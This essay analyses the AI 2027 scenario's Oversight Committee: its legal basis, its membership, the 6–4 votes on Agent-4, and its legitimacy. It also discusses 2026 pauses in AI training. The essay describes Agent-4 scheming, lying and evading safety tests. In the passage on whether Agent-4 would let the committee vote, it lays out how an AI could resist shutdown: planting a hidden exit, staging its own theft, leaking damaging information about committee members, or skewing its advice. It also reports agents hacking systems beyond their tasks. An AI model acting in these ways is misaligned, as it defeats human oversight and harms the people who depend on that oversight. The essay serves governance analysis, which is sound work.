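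**Directors' duties.** Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and OpenBrain probably would be too. Delaware law puts the board of directors in charge of a company, unless its certificate of incorporation says otherwise, and requires the directors to be loyal to the company and its shareholders. Boards routinely limit their own freedom by contract, but a promise to obey an outside committee on the company's most important decision goes much further and could amount to giving away the board's authority. In 2024 Delaware gave companies more freedom to make such promises, but only to current or prospective shareholders. The government would therefore be in a stronger position if it bought shares first, or if the shareholders agreed to write the committee into the certificate.

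A company's existing structure could be an obstacle, as at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that only OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint directors of its business arm, and that safety and security decisions there must consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. An official who voted to keep using a suspect AI because China was two months behind might be applying a different standard. A Pentagon contract could not by itself replace the company's own rules.

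**Officials' conflicts of interest.** A federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in government matters that affect their own finances or those of an organisation they serve as a director or officer. The President and Vice President are exempt. In 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the law generally applies even when an official sits on an outside board as part of his government job, unless he has a waiver or a statute allows it. An official on OpenBrain's board would therefore generally need a waiver or statutory permission to work on its defence contracts. The flexibility of an OTA doesn't remove this restriction, because the parties remain subject to procurement ethics rules.

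This is a good reason to create a separate management committee instead of adding officials to the board. A committee member who owes no duty to OpenBrain can act only for the government, and the law on outside directorships may not apply to him. The drawback is that the board remains legally responsible for the company while the committee makes the crucial decision.

### Real companies with government representatives

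The US government has secured a voice inside private companies before. The table compares three arrangements with the scenario's committee.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who represents the government's interest | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMSAT, 1962 | An act of Congress authorising the company | Three of 15 directors, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent | Any board matter, but only as a minority |
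| Government security committees in foreign-owned defence contractors | An agreement with the Defense Department, which the company needs for its security clearance | US citizens on the company's board who hold clearances, including outsiders the department approves | How the company protects classified and export-controlled information |
| US Steel's "golden share", 2025 | A national security agreement, in return for approval of Nippon Steel's takeover | The President or his nominee, who can also appoint one director | A veto over listed decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending jobs abroad |
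| Oversight Committee, 2027 | An amended defence contract | Several government employees | Whether OpenBrain uses its most capable AI |

COMSAT, a private company that Congress set up to run satellite communications, looks most like joint management. The President appointed three directors, telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. The President's appointees were not there to pass on his instructions. The first three were the chairman of General Motors, a trade union leader and a university president. The statute also said that COMSAT was not a government agency. Congress openly decided how much influence the public should have before the company began work, whereas in the scenario, the White House improvises an arrangement in the middle of a scandal.

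Security committees are the best precedent for doing this by agreement. The Defense Department already persuades foreign-owned companies to create permanent security committees within their boards, because the companies cannot do classified work without a clearance. OpenBrain's staff need clearances from mid-2027, so officials could threaten to withhold them unless the company agreed to a similar committee. However, the members of these committees are not serving officials, and they oversee security rather than the whole research programme. A committee at OpenBrain might stop foreign spies from reaching Agent-4, but it would have no obvious authority to shelve Agent-4 for being misaligned.

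The golden share at US Steel gives the President more direct power. In September 2025 the company reversed a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration made clear that it would use its veto. The government obtained the share through its power to block foreign takeovers, which is part of the Defense Production Act. The Act can therefore lead to a presidential veto inside a company, but only when a foreign investor needs permission. OpenBrain would be vulnerable to this approach if it wanted a large investment from abroad. Otherwise the President would need something else to offer in exchange for a veto.

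The government bought about a tenth of Intel in August 2025 but took no seat on the board, which suggests that owning shares need not bring a role in management. The White House Accord of 2026 also leaves the companies' own boards in charge. These cases make some form of negotiated government influence over OpenBrain quite plausible, but none of them gives serving officials a vote on a company's central technical decisions.

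### A project under full government control

The alternative is for the government to run the work itself. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a single US project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across all cognitive areas, without taking a position on whether the country should have one. Her proposal includes a board with binding powers, established by Congress. This would settle much of the uncertainty about the OpenBrain contract, because members would hold a public office with defined powers and creating the board would not require a company's permission.

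Civilians would lead the board, which would consist of technical experts who understand catastrophic risks from AI. It would decide whether the project could train a model with substantially more computing power, or use a new model for particular kinds of research. Before each major step, technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

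These rules would have changed the decision about Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using the system before debating its safety, so those who want to stop it have to win a vote. Hastings-Woodhouse would require approval before internal use began, and those who wanted to proceed would need the larger majority. She doesn't specify its size, but a 6–4 vote to continue would fail under a two-thirds rule. Junior staff could also stop a training run immediately if they suspected an extreme danger, but extending the pause would require more senior approval.

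She draws on several American institutions whose powers vary considerably. The Interim Committee of 1945 advised the President on atomic energy and the use of the bomb. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations did not bind it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five expert members, whom the Senate must confirm, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closest to what she wants because it makes binding decisions on safety.

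Her board would have no authority over how the country uses AI against its rivals. She wants it to keep to technical safety as far as possible and leave diplomacy and strategy to other parts of government, partly to avoid concentrating power. She concedes that safety and strategy are hard to separate, since fear of losing to a rival can affect how much risk people accept. OpenBrain's committee, by contrast, weighs the evidence of misalignment and the race with China in the same vote, and some of its members would lose power if work slowed down.

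Full government control has its own dangers, because a President who ran the only advanced AI project would not have to bargain with a company's leaders, who provide at least some check on him in the scenario. Hastings-Woodhouse's report does not cover the wider problem of concentrated power, but she points out that inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, could examine such a project. If the project were a defence contract, the Defense Department's inspector general could have jurisdiction. The same reasoning would apply to OpenBrain's contract, although AI 2027 never mentions an inspector general.

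Time is the main practical obstacle to a statutory board. Congress would have to pass a law, and the President would have to find qualified members and possibly get them through the Senate. That could easily use up the two-month lead over China, whereas an amended contract needs only two signatures. The board would be a realistic alternative only if Congress created it well before anyone had evidence against Agent-4.

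## The vote to race or slow down

The Oversight Committee's first decision, in October 2027, is whether to grant the worried researchers' request and stop all internal use of Agent-4.

### The arguments before the committee

The researchers argue that OpenBrain is making years of progress in weeks and that the whole project depends on Agent-4. They think Agent-4 may be misaligned. If it is, continuing to trust Agent-4 could lead to an AI takeover.

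They can't prove that Agent-4 is misaligned, because the tests that alarmed them also produce false alarms. But AI 2027 gives them a stronger argument in an appendix. OpenBrain's safety team has studied what would happen if one of its AIs were scheming against the company, and has reasonably clear evidence that the scheming would survive training and that nobody would be able to tell. This doesn't show that Agent-4 is scheming, but it means that passing the usual tests wouldn't rule it out, so the committee can't settle the question by ordering more of them.

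Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could probably do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside a secure datacentre. China's DeepCent is two months behind, so slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to them.

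The fallback is weak, since Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitor and also runs the company's cybersecurity. The argument about China is harder to answer, and members could disagree about it even if they all interpreted the evidence the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down has an even chance of preventing a takeover by Agent-4 and an even chance of handing the lead to China. A member who thinks Chinese leadership would be half as bad as an AI takeover should then vote to slow down only if he puts the risk of a takeover above 50%. For a member who thinks it would be a tenth as bad, the threshold is 10%.

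The CEO's compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring lets a hesitant member vote to continue without appearing to ignore the warning. The compromise is seriously flawed because an AI that has learned to look good to its trainers can do the same in further training and keep its goals. AI 2027 makes this point about Agent-3, and it applies more strongly to Agent-4.

### Two votes of six to four

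In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess because of immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. AI 2027 gives no reasons for that vote, adding only that OpenBrain's official story is about new safety measures and that its leaders are too easily convinced these have worked. AI 2027 doesn't say who voted which way in either ending.

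The public pressure and the fear arise before the story splits, so they can't explain why the committee slows down in only one ending. This is a gap in the story, though a forgivable one if the vote was meant to be close enough to go either way.

After the vote to continue, the safety team has nobody left to appeal to. OpenBrain applies the quick fixes, and Agent-4 behaves more cautiously while it designs its successor. OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers in the silo, the small group of people who know what the newest AI can do. These researchers keep writing urgent memos, which the company continues to ignore.

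The vote to slow down doesn't give the researchers what they asked for either. The members who want to race are still influential, and OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first. But it locks the shared memory that the copies used to exchange thoughts. Half a million copies must now write to each other in English, and weaker AIs are fast enough to read all of it. Several dozen outside researchers join the project, quintupling its alignment expertise. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after catching it in contradictory lies.

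The slowdown later sets OpenBrain back. Safer-1, which replaces Agent-4, speeds up AI research 20-fold, whereas Agent-4 had reached 70-fold. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent, and it regains the lead only because the President has given it the computing power of its American rivals.

The best argument for slowing down is therefore that the first steps produce evidence. Locking the memory is easy to reverse, and it helps settle within weeks a question that the committee had to vote on with incomplete evidence. But the vote doesn't end OpenBrain's dependence on Agent-4 as fully as the main text suggests. According to a footnote, the company uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because humans working without it would have little chance of keeping up.

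### How much depends on a few people

Four members want to slow down in one ending and six in the other. Two changed votes separate the scenario's two futures.

If one vote changed, the committee would split 5–5, and the scenario has no rule for breaking a tie. In most committees a tied motion fails. Agent-4 is already in use, so a tie on a motion to stop using it would presumably leave it running, and five votes would be enough to block a slowdown.

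To see how sensitive the result is, suppose that ten members vote independently and each favours slowing down with the same probability, *p*. The chance that six or more vote to slow down is the sum of C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*) for *k* from 6 to 10, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of ten.

| Chance that each member favours slowing | Six or more vote to slow | 5–5 tie | Six or more vote to continue |
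|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast of how a real committee would vote. A moderate shift in opinion, from 0.4 to 0.6, makes a vote to slow nearly four times as likely. If each member is equally likely to vote either way, there is a one-in-four chance of a tie, so the lack of a tie-breaking rule is a real defect in the design.

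Real votes would not be independent, because the members hear the same briefing, the officials work for the same President, and the company leaders have to keep working with one another. The scenario mentions "several" government employees without giving a number. If four of the ten members were officials and all four wanted to slow down, they would still need at least two of the six company leaders. If each leader independently had a 20% chance of joining them, the motion would pass about a third of the time. With a 30% chance each, it would pass 58% of the time. If the four officials opposed a slowdown, it would need all six company leaders to pass, so at either of these odds the officials could almost always block it.

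### Voting against one's own power

Members may be reluctant to slow down because the company leaders would give up their advantage over competitors, and the officials would give up an advantage over China.

Real companies face similar incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls AI datacentre construction the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and links roughly 40% of the stock market to AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that everyone slowed down. Fortune (2026) reports that experts see the same problem, since a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. In the scenario, OpenBrain is far enough ahead to ignore the other American companies, but not DeepCent.

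However, a member who believes the researchers' warnings about Agent-4 has a selfish reason to slow down, because he would lose all his power if Agent-4 took over. Officials also have to think about voters and subpoenas. In the slowdown ending, the committee becomes much more powerful, though OpenBrain's leaders have to share that power with the heads of the companies they were beating.

Self-interest affects the vote mostly by shaping what members are willing to believe. People with a lot to lose from a warning tend to look for reasons to doubt it, and they can find plenty when the evidence is circumstantial. This makes a vote to slow down less likely than the strength of the evidence alone would suggest, especially among the company leaders.

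### Whether Agent-4 would let the committee vote against it

By October, Agent-4 has considerable control over OpenBrain's daily work. A critic asked Kokotajlo why such a capable AI would wait quietly while a few people decided whether to shut it down, and he called this the best objection the team had received.

Kokotajlo offered several possible explanations. Agent-4 may be superb at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to be sure of the result. It could have tried to escape or hack the datacentres while the humans were still collecting evidence, but that would have been extremely risky. The committee might also decide, out of Agent-4's sight, to lock the shared memory, and act before it could respond. If Agent-4 were persuasive enough to win the vote, the scenario's race ending would follow, so the objection counts only against the slowdown ending.

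The critic replied that doing nothing was risky for Agent-4 too, and that it had safer options than an open escape. It could leave itself a hidden way out of the company's network, or let a competitor steal it and blame the theft on the difficulty of cyberdefence. It could also leak damaging information about cautious employees and committee members, or give better advice to the people who wanted to continue. Locking the memory would need planning and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system in charge of cybersecurity.

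Kokotajlo agreed that these strategies were plausible but doubted that they were all low-risk. He thought a hidden exit or a staged theft was probably riskier for Agent-4 than political influence, which he had already accepted as a reason to consider the slowdown ending less likely.

He also said that nobody had tried any of this in the team's tabletop exercises, though he allowed that the players might have lacked imagination. This is the most direct result the exercises gave on this part of the story, but it is weak evidence, because a human playing Agent-4 for an afternoon can't search for strategies as a superhuman AI could, and a player on the committee has no career or company at stake.

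Kokotajlo's best reply is the idea of uneven abilities. It fits the story, in which OpenBrain builds Agent-4 for research and only Agent-5 masters office politics. But Agent-4 would not need that mastery. Slightly more helpful advice to one side might be enough to decide a 6–4 vote, and nobody could easily distinguish it from an honest opinion. The members would be safer if they took no advice from Agent-4 about the vote and discussed it away from any system Agent-4 could read, but the scenario mentions neither precaution.

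### More than two choices

Critics can reasonably object that the committee had more than the two choices it appears to have. It could have allowed Agent-4 to do some kinds of work but not others, or let isolated copies run while the main system was off. It could also have set a date for a second vote, or advised the President to approach China before deciding anything.

The AI Futures Project itself now distinguishes more than two strategies. Timewell lists the five in its later work:

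- Plan A is an agreement with China to slow down together.
- Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects.
- Plan C is to spend some of America's lead on safety.
- Plan D is to race at full speed.
- Plan S is to halt indefinitely.

The committee votes on whether to follow something like Plan C or something like Plan D. Opponents of a slowdown mention Plans A and B but dismiss them, and nobody proposes Plan S.

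The committee controls one company and has at most two months before DeepCent catches up, so it lacks the authority to make a treaty and probably the time. Some of the intermediate options do appear after the vote to slow, which begins with restrictions on Agent-4 rather than a shutdown. The vote to continue also comes with some extra safety measures. The two votes differ in whether OpenBrain treats Agent-4 as trustworthy while it looks for more evidence. The committee had to choose one or the other, but it could have made that choice for two weeks instead of permanently. In the race ending, the members never seem to reconsider.

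### Whether a US government would pause

In a 2025 interview, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He worried that China might not pause as well, leaving Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

His answer is close to the argument that the less worried researchers make to the committee. He didn't reject a pause, which is notable for an official whose administration wants to beat China. But he was answering a hypothetical question with no deadline. If he is uncertain even then, he might well vote to continue when DeepCent is two months behind.

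President Trump made a similar argument about a much smaller measure in May 2026, when he was due to sign an order creating a voluntary system for vetting AI models. The Decoder reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run AI companies, and the former White House adviser David Sacks phoned to warn him that the reviews could slow development. Trump cancelled the signing a few hours before it was due to begin, so a handful of people had changed national policy in less than a day and without a vote. According to JBizNews' *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute*, he told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In June he ordered a lighter version of the voluntary review scheme.

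His administration has nevertheless stopped people from using an AI. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to it and to the more powerful Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* describes a call from the White House followed by a 90-minute ultimatum. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It responded to the order by turning off both models for all customers.

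The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public, but Newsday reports that Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved. The government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to DW.

This order is the best real evidence that American officials would stop a leading AI system despite the race with China. They issued it on an afternoon's notice, based on evidence that the company disputed. But they were worried about what customers might do with the models, and stopping sales doesn't stop a company's research. The order most resembled the committee's decision in covering Anthropic's own foreign employees, which DW reports. Export controls can therefore restrict who uses a model inside a company, but they would do little about Agent-4, which does most of OpenBrain's research by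 itself.

### Who decided to pause in 2026

The 2026 pauses in AI training were closer to what the scenario's researchers wanted, and the companies announced them as their own decisions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each piece of work separately before allowing it to resume.

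In August OpenAI disclosed a longer interruption. *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it ran smaller tests. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources into safety work.

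Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses AI model training after agents probe government websites*, reports that OpenAI stopped training its newest models again in late September, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, citing NBC News, says the decision came within hours of the company disclosing that it was reviewing a series of incidents from the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and said it might pause again. Anthropic also paused some of its work during the year and presented this as its own choice.

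OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain added that the bar is particularly high for models the company releases to users. That leaves open what OpenAI would tolerate from a model it used only internally, which is the question about Agent-4.

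Officials do not appear to have taken part in these decisions. OpenAI credits three outside organisations with examining the Hugging Face incident: the security firm CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The government had a clear interest in September because the agents had been on its websites, but The Insider reports that Trump considered the fears exaggerated and planned no restrictions himself.

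These cases count against the view that companies never slow down voluntarily. They also suggest that joint management isn't necessary for a pause, and might delay one if officials were keener to race than the company's own safety staff. But OpenAI had easier decisions to make than the committee does. Its agents had broken into another company, whereas the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. A pause also used up less of the lead. Two weeks is about a quarter of the committee's two-month lead but only about 7% of a seven-month lead, roughly the gap the AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026.

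A company that pauses training voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. The Kyrgyz news agency 24.kg reports in *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей* that OpenAI restarted training after strengthening its defences and disconnecting network access. METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in its internal controls. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults in the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not yet confirmed that every problem was solved. A committee with independent members could have required the researchers' confirmation before training restarted, although nothing in the scenario indicates that OpenBrain's committee would do so.

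In late July, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Axios reports that one signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The petition asked for assurance that everyone else is slowing down too, which neither a company nor the Oversight Committee can provide.

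### The authors' proposal for a verified slowdown

Kokotajlo and five co-authors published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. It presents "Plan A", which they describe as a recommendation and not a prediction. In this plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise have arrived. The plan describes events year by year from 2027 and depends on each country being able to check that the other is keeping its promises.

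AI companies would continue their work, but slowly. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check what they do. Larsen, a co-author, wants the change to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". People who want faster progress and don't accept that superintelligence would be so dangerous have already criticized the plan.

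Plan A would remove the strongest argument for continuing to use Agent-4. If DeepCent were slowing down too, and the United States could verify it, OpenBrain could spend months investigating its AI without losing the lead. Outside researchers would also have seen the evidence much earlier, so the decision would not depend on ten people in a closed meeting.

The obvious difficulty is getting China to agree and then comply. Hajdari (2026) reported in July that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. According to The Insider, however, Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in September to exchange information about AI risks and coordinate on safety. The agreement falls far short of a limit on development, but it gives the two governments a channel for discussing one.

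Choussat and Khoja (2026) reject the claim that an international AI slowdown is unworkable. Their title, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggests that they think it lacks political will. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 describes a similar problem. In December 2027 its diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, and both countries have been developing the technology to enforce an agreement. They still do nothing, because neither government wants to be seen to give in and neither is convinced that the technology would expose cheating. Plan A needs both governments to overcome this distrust, and it gives them more time by starting before either has an AI like Agent-4.

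The AI Futures Project has also worked on measures the United States could take alone. It published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In November, according to the project's list of posts, it proposed slowing AI by reallocating computing power and requiring companies to disclose verifiably how they use it. According to the title of another November post, the "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration of AI research by AI itself, now looks likely to happen in 2027 after all. That would leave little time to negotiate Plan A. Kokotajlo admitted to Axios in July that his audience would probably not listen, but he thought it was still worth recommending what would be good.

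## Who sits on the committee and whom they represent

The committee that votes on Agent-4 in October 2027 consists of OpenBrain's leaders and "several government employees." By the end of November, the committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the rivals it has absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the President.

### What the scenario leaves open

Kokotajlo and colleagues identify only one individual member, the President. Under the ranges they give, officials could hold anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the seats, so readers can't tell whether either side could outvote the other. They describe power in the new structure as balanced between chief executives and officials but "overseen by the President", who is also a member. He could have one vote among many or effectively be in charge.

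In their summary of the scenario, the people on the first committee who decide about Agent-4 are OpenBrain's leaders and "senior DOD officials" (Defense Department officials). This fits the main text, since the committee exists through a defence contract, but it suggests a narrower group than "government employees" does. Of the 50 officials whom Kokotajlo and colleagues list as knowing about OpenBrain's newest AI earlier in 2027, only ten work for the Defense Department. Fifteen are from the White House, ten each from the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five from the government's AI safety institute. The safety institute's staff would probably be better at judging the evidence against Agent-4, and defence officials would have more reason to think about China. The Senate has to confirm most senior defence officials, so Congress has at least approved them for their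 regular jobs, while White House staff generally need no such approval.

The scenario also omits who appoints the members, who can remove them, how long they serve and who chairs the meetings. By contrast, The Decoder reports that OpenAI publicly named the chair and other members of its own Safety and Security Committee, who included a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony, and made the committee answerable to the board.

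When a committee splits 6–4, the power to remove members can matter more than a vote. If the President could replace officials at will, he could reverse the October decision by replacing two who disagreed with him, even if he were not a member. A chair could also influence the result by choosing when to hold the vote or how long the worried researchers may speak.

### Where the members' mandates come from

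Every member has some right to the job they hold outside the committee. The scenario has no rules on this, so the table follows ordinary American practice.

| Member | Who gave him his position | Who can remove him | What the position covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The President | American voters | Voters at an election, or Congress by impeachment | Running the executive branch for four years |
| Other officials | The President or his appointees, sometimes with the Senate's consent | Usually the President or his appointees | The work of their departments |
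| OpenBrain's executives | The board, which shareholders normally elect | The board | Running OpenBrain |
| Executives from absorbed rivals | Their old boards, then a deal with the President | Unclear | Unclear once OpenBrain has their computing power |

None of these positions includes a right to decide what a superintelligence does, and combining them doesn't create one. Voters chose the President to run the executive branch within limits set by Congress and the courts, and shareholders chose OpenBrain's directors to look after a company, but nobody has asked either group to govern AI on everyone's behalf.

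The executives from rival companies have the weakest claim to represent anyone. OpenBrain's shareholders never chose them, and their own shareholders hired them to run companies that no longer have advanced AI projects. They sit on the committee because the President needed their cooperation.

It also matters whether a seat belongs to an office or to a person. The President's term ends in January 2029, and the Vice President wins the election to succeed him. If the government seats go with the offices, a new President could replace every official on the committee, so voters would have some indirect control over up to two-thirds of it. If members hold their seats personally, the election wouldn't change the membership, and a former President could keep helping to direct the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't address this, but they suspect the members would have settled their struggle for power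 during 2028 anyway.

The members are unsure whom they represent. In March 2028 they discuss whether to rewrite the Spec so that the AI balances everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans. Another option is a compromise between different views that gives each committee member equal weight, in which case the ten to twenty members would represent only themselves. They mostly avoid these questions because they have more urgent work.

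Executives and political leaders increasingly meet as partners. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a working lunch at the G7 summit in June 2026, where national leaders discussed regulation with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A new AI for Good Global Commission pairs chief executives with heads of state. These examples make the committee's mixed membership more plausible, but discussing regulation over lunch requires much less authority than voting on how a superintelligence behaves.

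### Who has no seat

The committee originated in a contract between OpenBrain and the executive branch, so both supply its members. Everyone else has to influence it from outside.

Congress can issue subpoenas and control public spending, but it has no vote on the committee. Courts can rule only on cases that someone brings. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo asked how the Supreme Court could tell whether a President was using AI unconstitutionally if the judges didn't know how the AI had been trained or what it was doing. He added that Congress wouldn't know either.

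By September 2028 the committee includes several of the President's allies but few supporters of the rival candidate. Unlike the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, it has no rule requiring balance between the parties. It still gives both major parties equal access to its AI for the election. Some members support this out of idealism, and others because they fear a colleague would expose them if they refused. The arrangement does not cover independents or smaller parties.

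OpenBrain's safety researchers can brief the committee but can't vote. Staff do save their CEO's job by protesting, though. Real employees have also put pressure on their leaders. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on the July petition asking Washington to help prepare a slowdown. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he was encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic had then more or less endorsed the idea.

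Foreign governments have no say on the committee, although its AI affects them enormously. In July 2028, the American and Chinese AIs agree on how to divide the resources of space, with most going to the American side. Washington and Beijing approve a treaty, though the Chinese leaders don't know about the AIs' secret bargain behind it. Nobody consults India or Brazil. By about 2030, countries are joining a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

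The American public has no direct representative except the President. Most people in the rest of the world have none at all.

### Three claims to control the AI

By November 2027, some of the people around OpenBrain are tempted to take control of the AI for themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine their justifications. The executives think the President may soon order the AIs to be loyal to him personally, so they must act first and work out the rest later. The President objects that nobody voted for the CEO, and plans to start with an executive order restoring democratic authority and find a longer-term solution afterwards.

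The CEO's side is right that a President who commanded the AIs alone would escape most of the limits on his office, and the President's side is right that the CEO is unelected. But both sides use these arguments to excuse a power grab, and both promise to deal with the difficult part later. The President has the better claim because he was elected, but that entitles him to take part in governing AI under the law, not to command it by decree.

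The enlarged committee works as a truce between the executives and the President. Neither side gets sole control, and members who want more power decide to wait. The truce protects the two sides from each other, but nobody in the negotiations represents anyone else.

During the 2028 campaign, the Vice President's opponent calls for Congress to control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow while events are moving so fast, and this satisfies most of the public.

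### Is Congress too slow?

The Vice President's reply has some merit. Safer-4, the superintelligence that OpenBrain completes in April 2028, runs at about 40 times human speed. Each copy does about 40 days' worth of thinking if the committee takes a day to decide something, and about a year and a half's worth if Congress takes two weeks.

Congress's recent record on AI is also mixed. In June 2026, Transformer described a federal AI bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan as the best yet but doubted it would get far. Congress did create a committee to study advanced AI. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in the AI law database AGORA, the provision was proposed in March 2025 and became law that December. The Defense Department had until April 2026 to set up the committee, whose report to Congress is due by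 the end of January 2027. The committee studies AI and develops policy for the department, so it has far less power than the scenario's committee.

The emergency explains why the committee began without Congress much better than it explains why the committee continues without it. A nine-month legislative process would be far too slow for the vote on Agent-4, when DeepCent is two months behind. But the Vice President is speaking in September 2028, ten months after the committee took on its larger role. If the White House had asked for a law when the role expanded, even a nine-month process could have finished by August. The steering committee became law as part of the annual defence act, which Congress usually passes in December, so the White House could have had a suitable bill within weeks. By September the United States also has a treaty with China, and the immediate danger of war has passed.

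Congress can also move quickly when it is frightened. It authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the text was short and broad, and presidents used it for two decades to justify force against groups it didn't name. A law on superintelligence written that quickly could give the committee open-ended authority.

In that reply, the Vice President also confuses making the committee's rules with making its decisions. Congress created the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee by law, but the committee changes rates without asking Congress first. Its 12 voting members are seven governors confirmed by the Senate and five presidents of regional reserve banks, which have private banks as shareholders. A similar law could have let the Oversight Committee act within hours, while specifying who sat on it and what it had to report.

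His opponent's proposal also has a problem, because Congress can't simply run the AI itself. In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto an airport authority's decisions. Giving legislators seats on the Oversight Committee might fail for the same reason. Congress could more safely set the committee's rules, confirm its members and control its funding.

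It could also prepare before a crisis. The think tank IFP recommends giving the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly. Any rule made in advance must still cover what happens when the government is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which CAISI must evaluate new models but can't block them, and companies may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. Delays would then benefit the company. Requiring companies to wait for the evaluation would be more cautious, but delays would give up some of the lead over China.

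One reason Kokotajlo and colleagues give for involving Congress is that a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. If, for illustration, one powerful person in ten would take a serious personal risk to protect the public, a randomly chosen group of ten would have a 35% chance of containing nobody like that, and a group of 20 would have a 12% chance. For the 535 members of Congress, the chance would be practically zero. Even as a minority, such people could expose a plot or delay a vote until the next election.

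### Judging the committee's legitimacy

The committee has power by 2028, but whether it has legitimacy, meaning the right to decide for others, depends on the standard used. Political theorists commonly ask whether the people a body affects have authorised it, and whether it answers to anyone, produces good results and leaves people free from arbitrary power.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers a way to make some of these standards precise. It rates six real arrangements, including the regulation of medical AI and the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies, as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six questions. Two of the questions cover accountability and freedom from arbitrary power. Authorisation and results don't have their own questions, but the paper's test of legitimacy is related to authorisation. The test is whether a body publicly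 justifies its decisions in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept.

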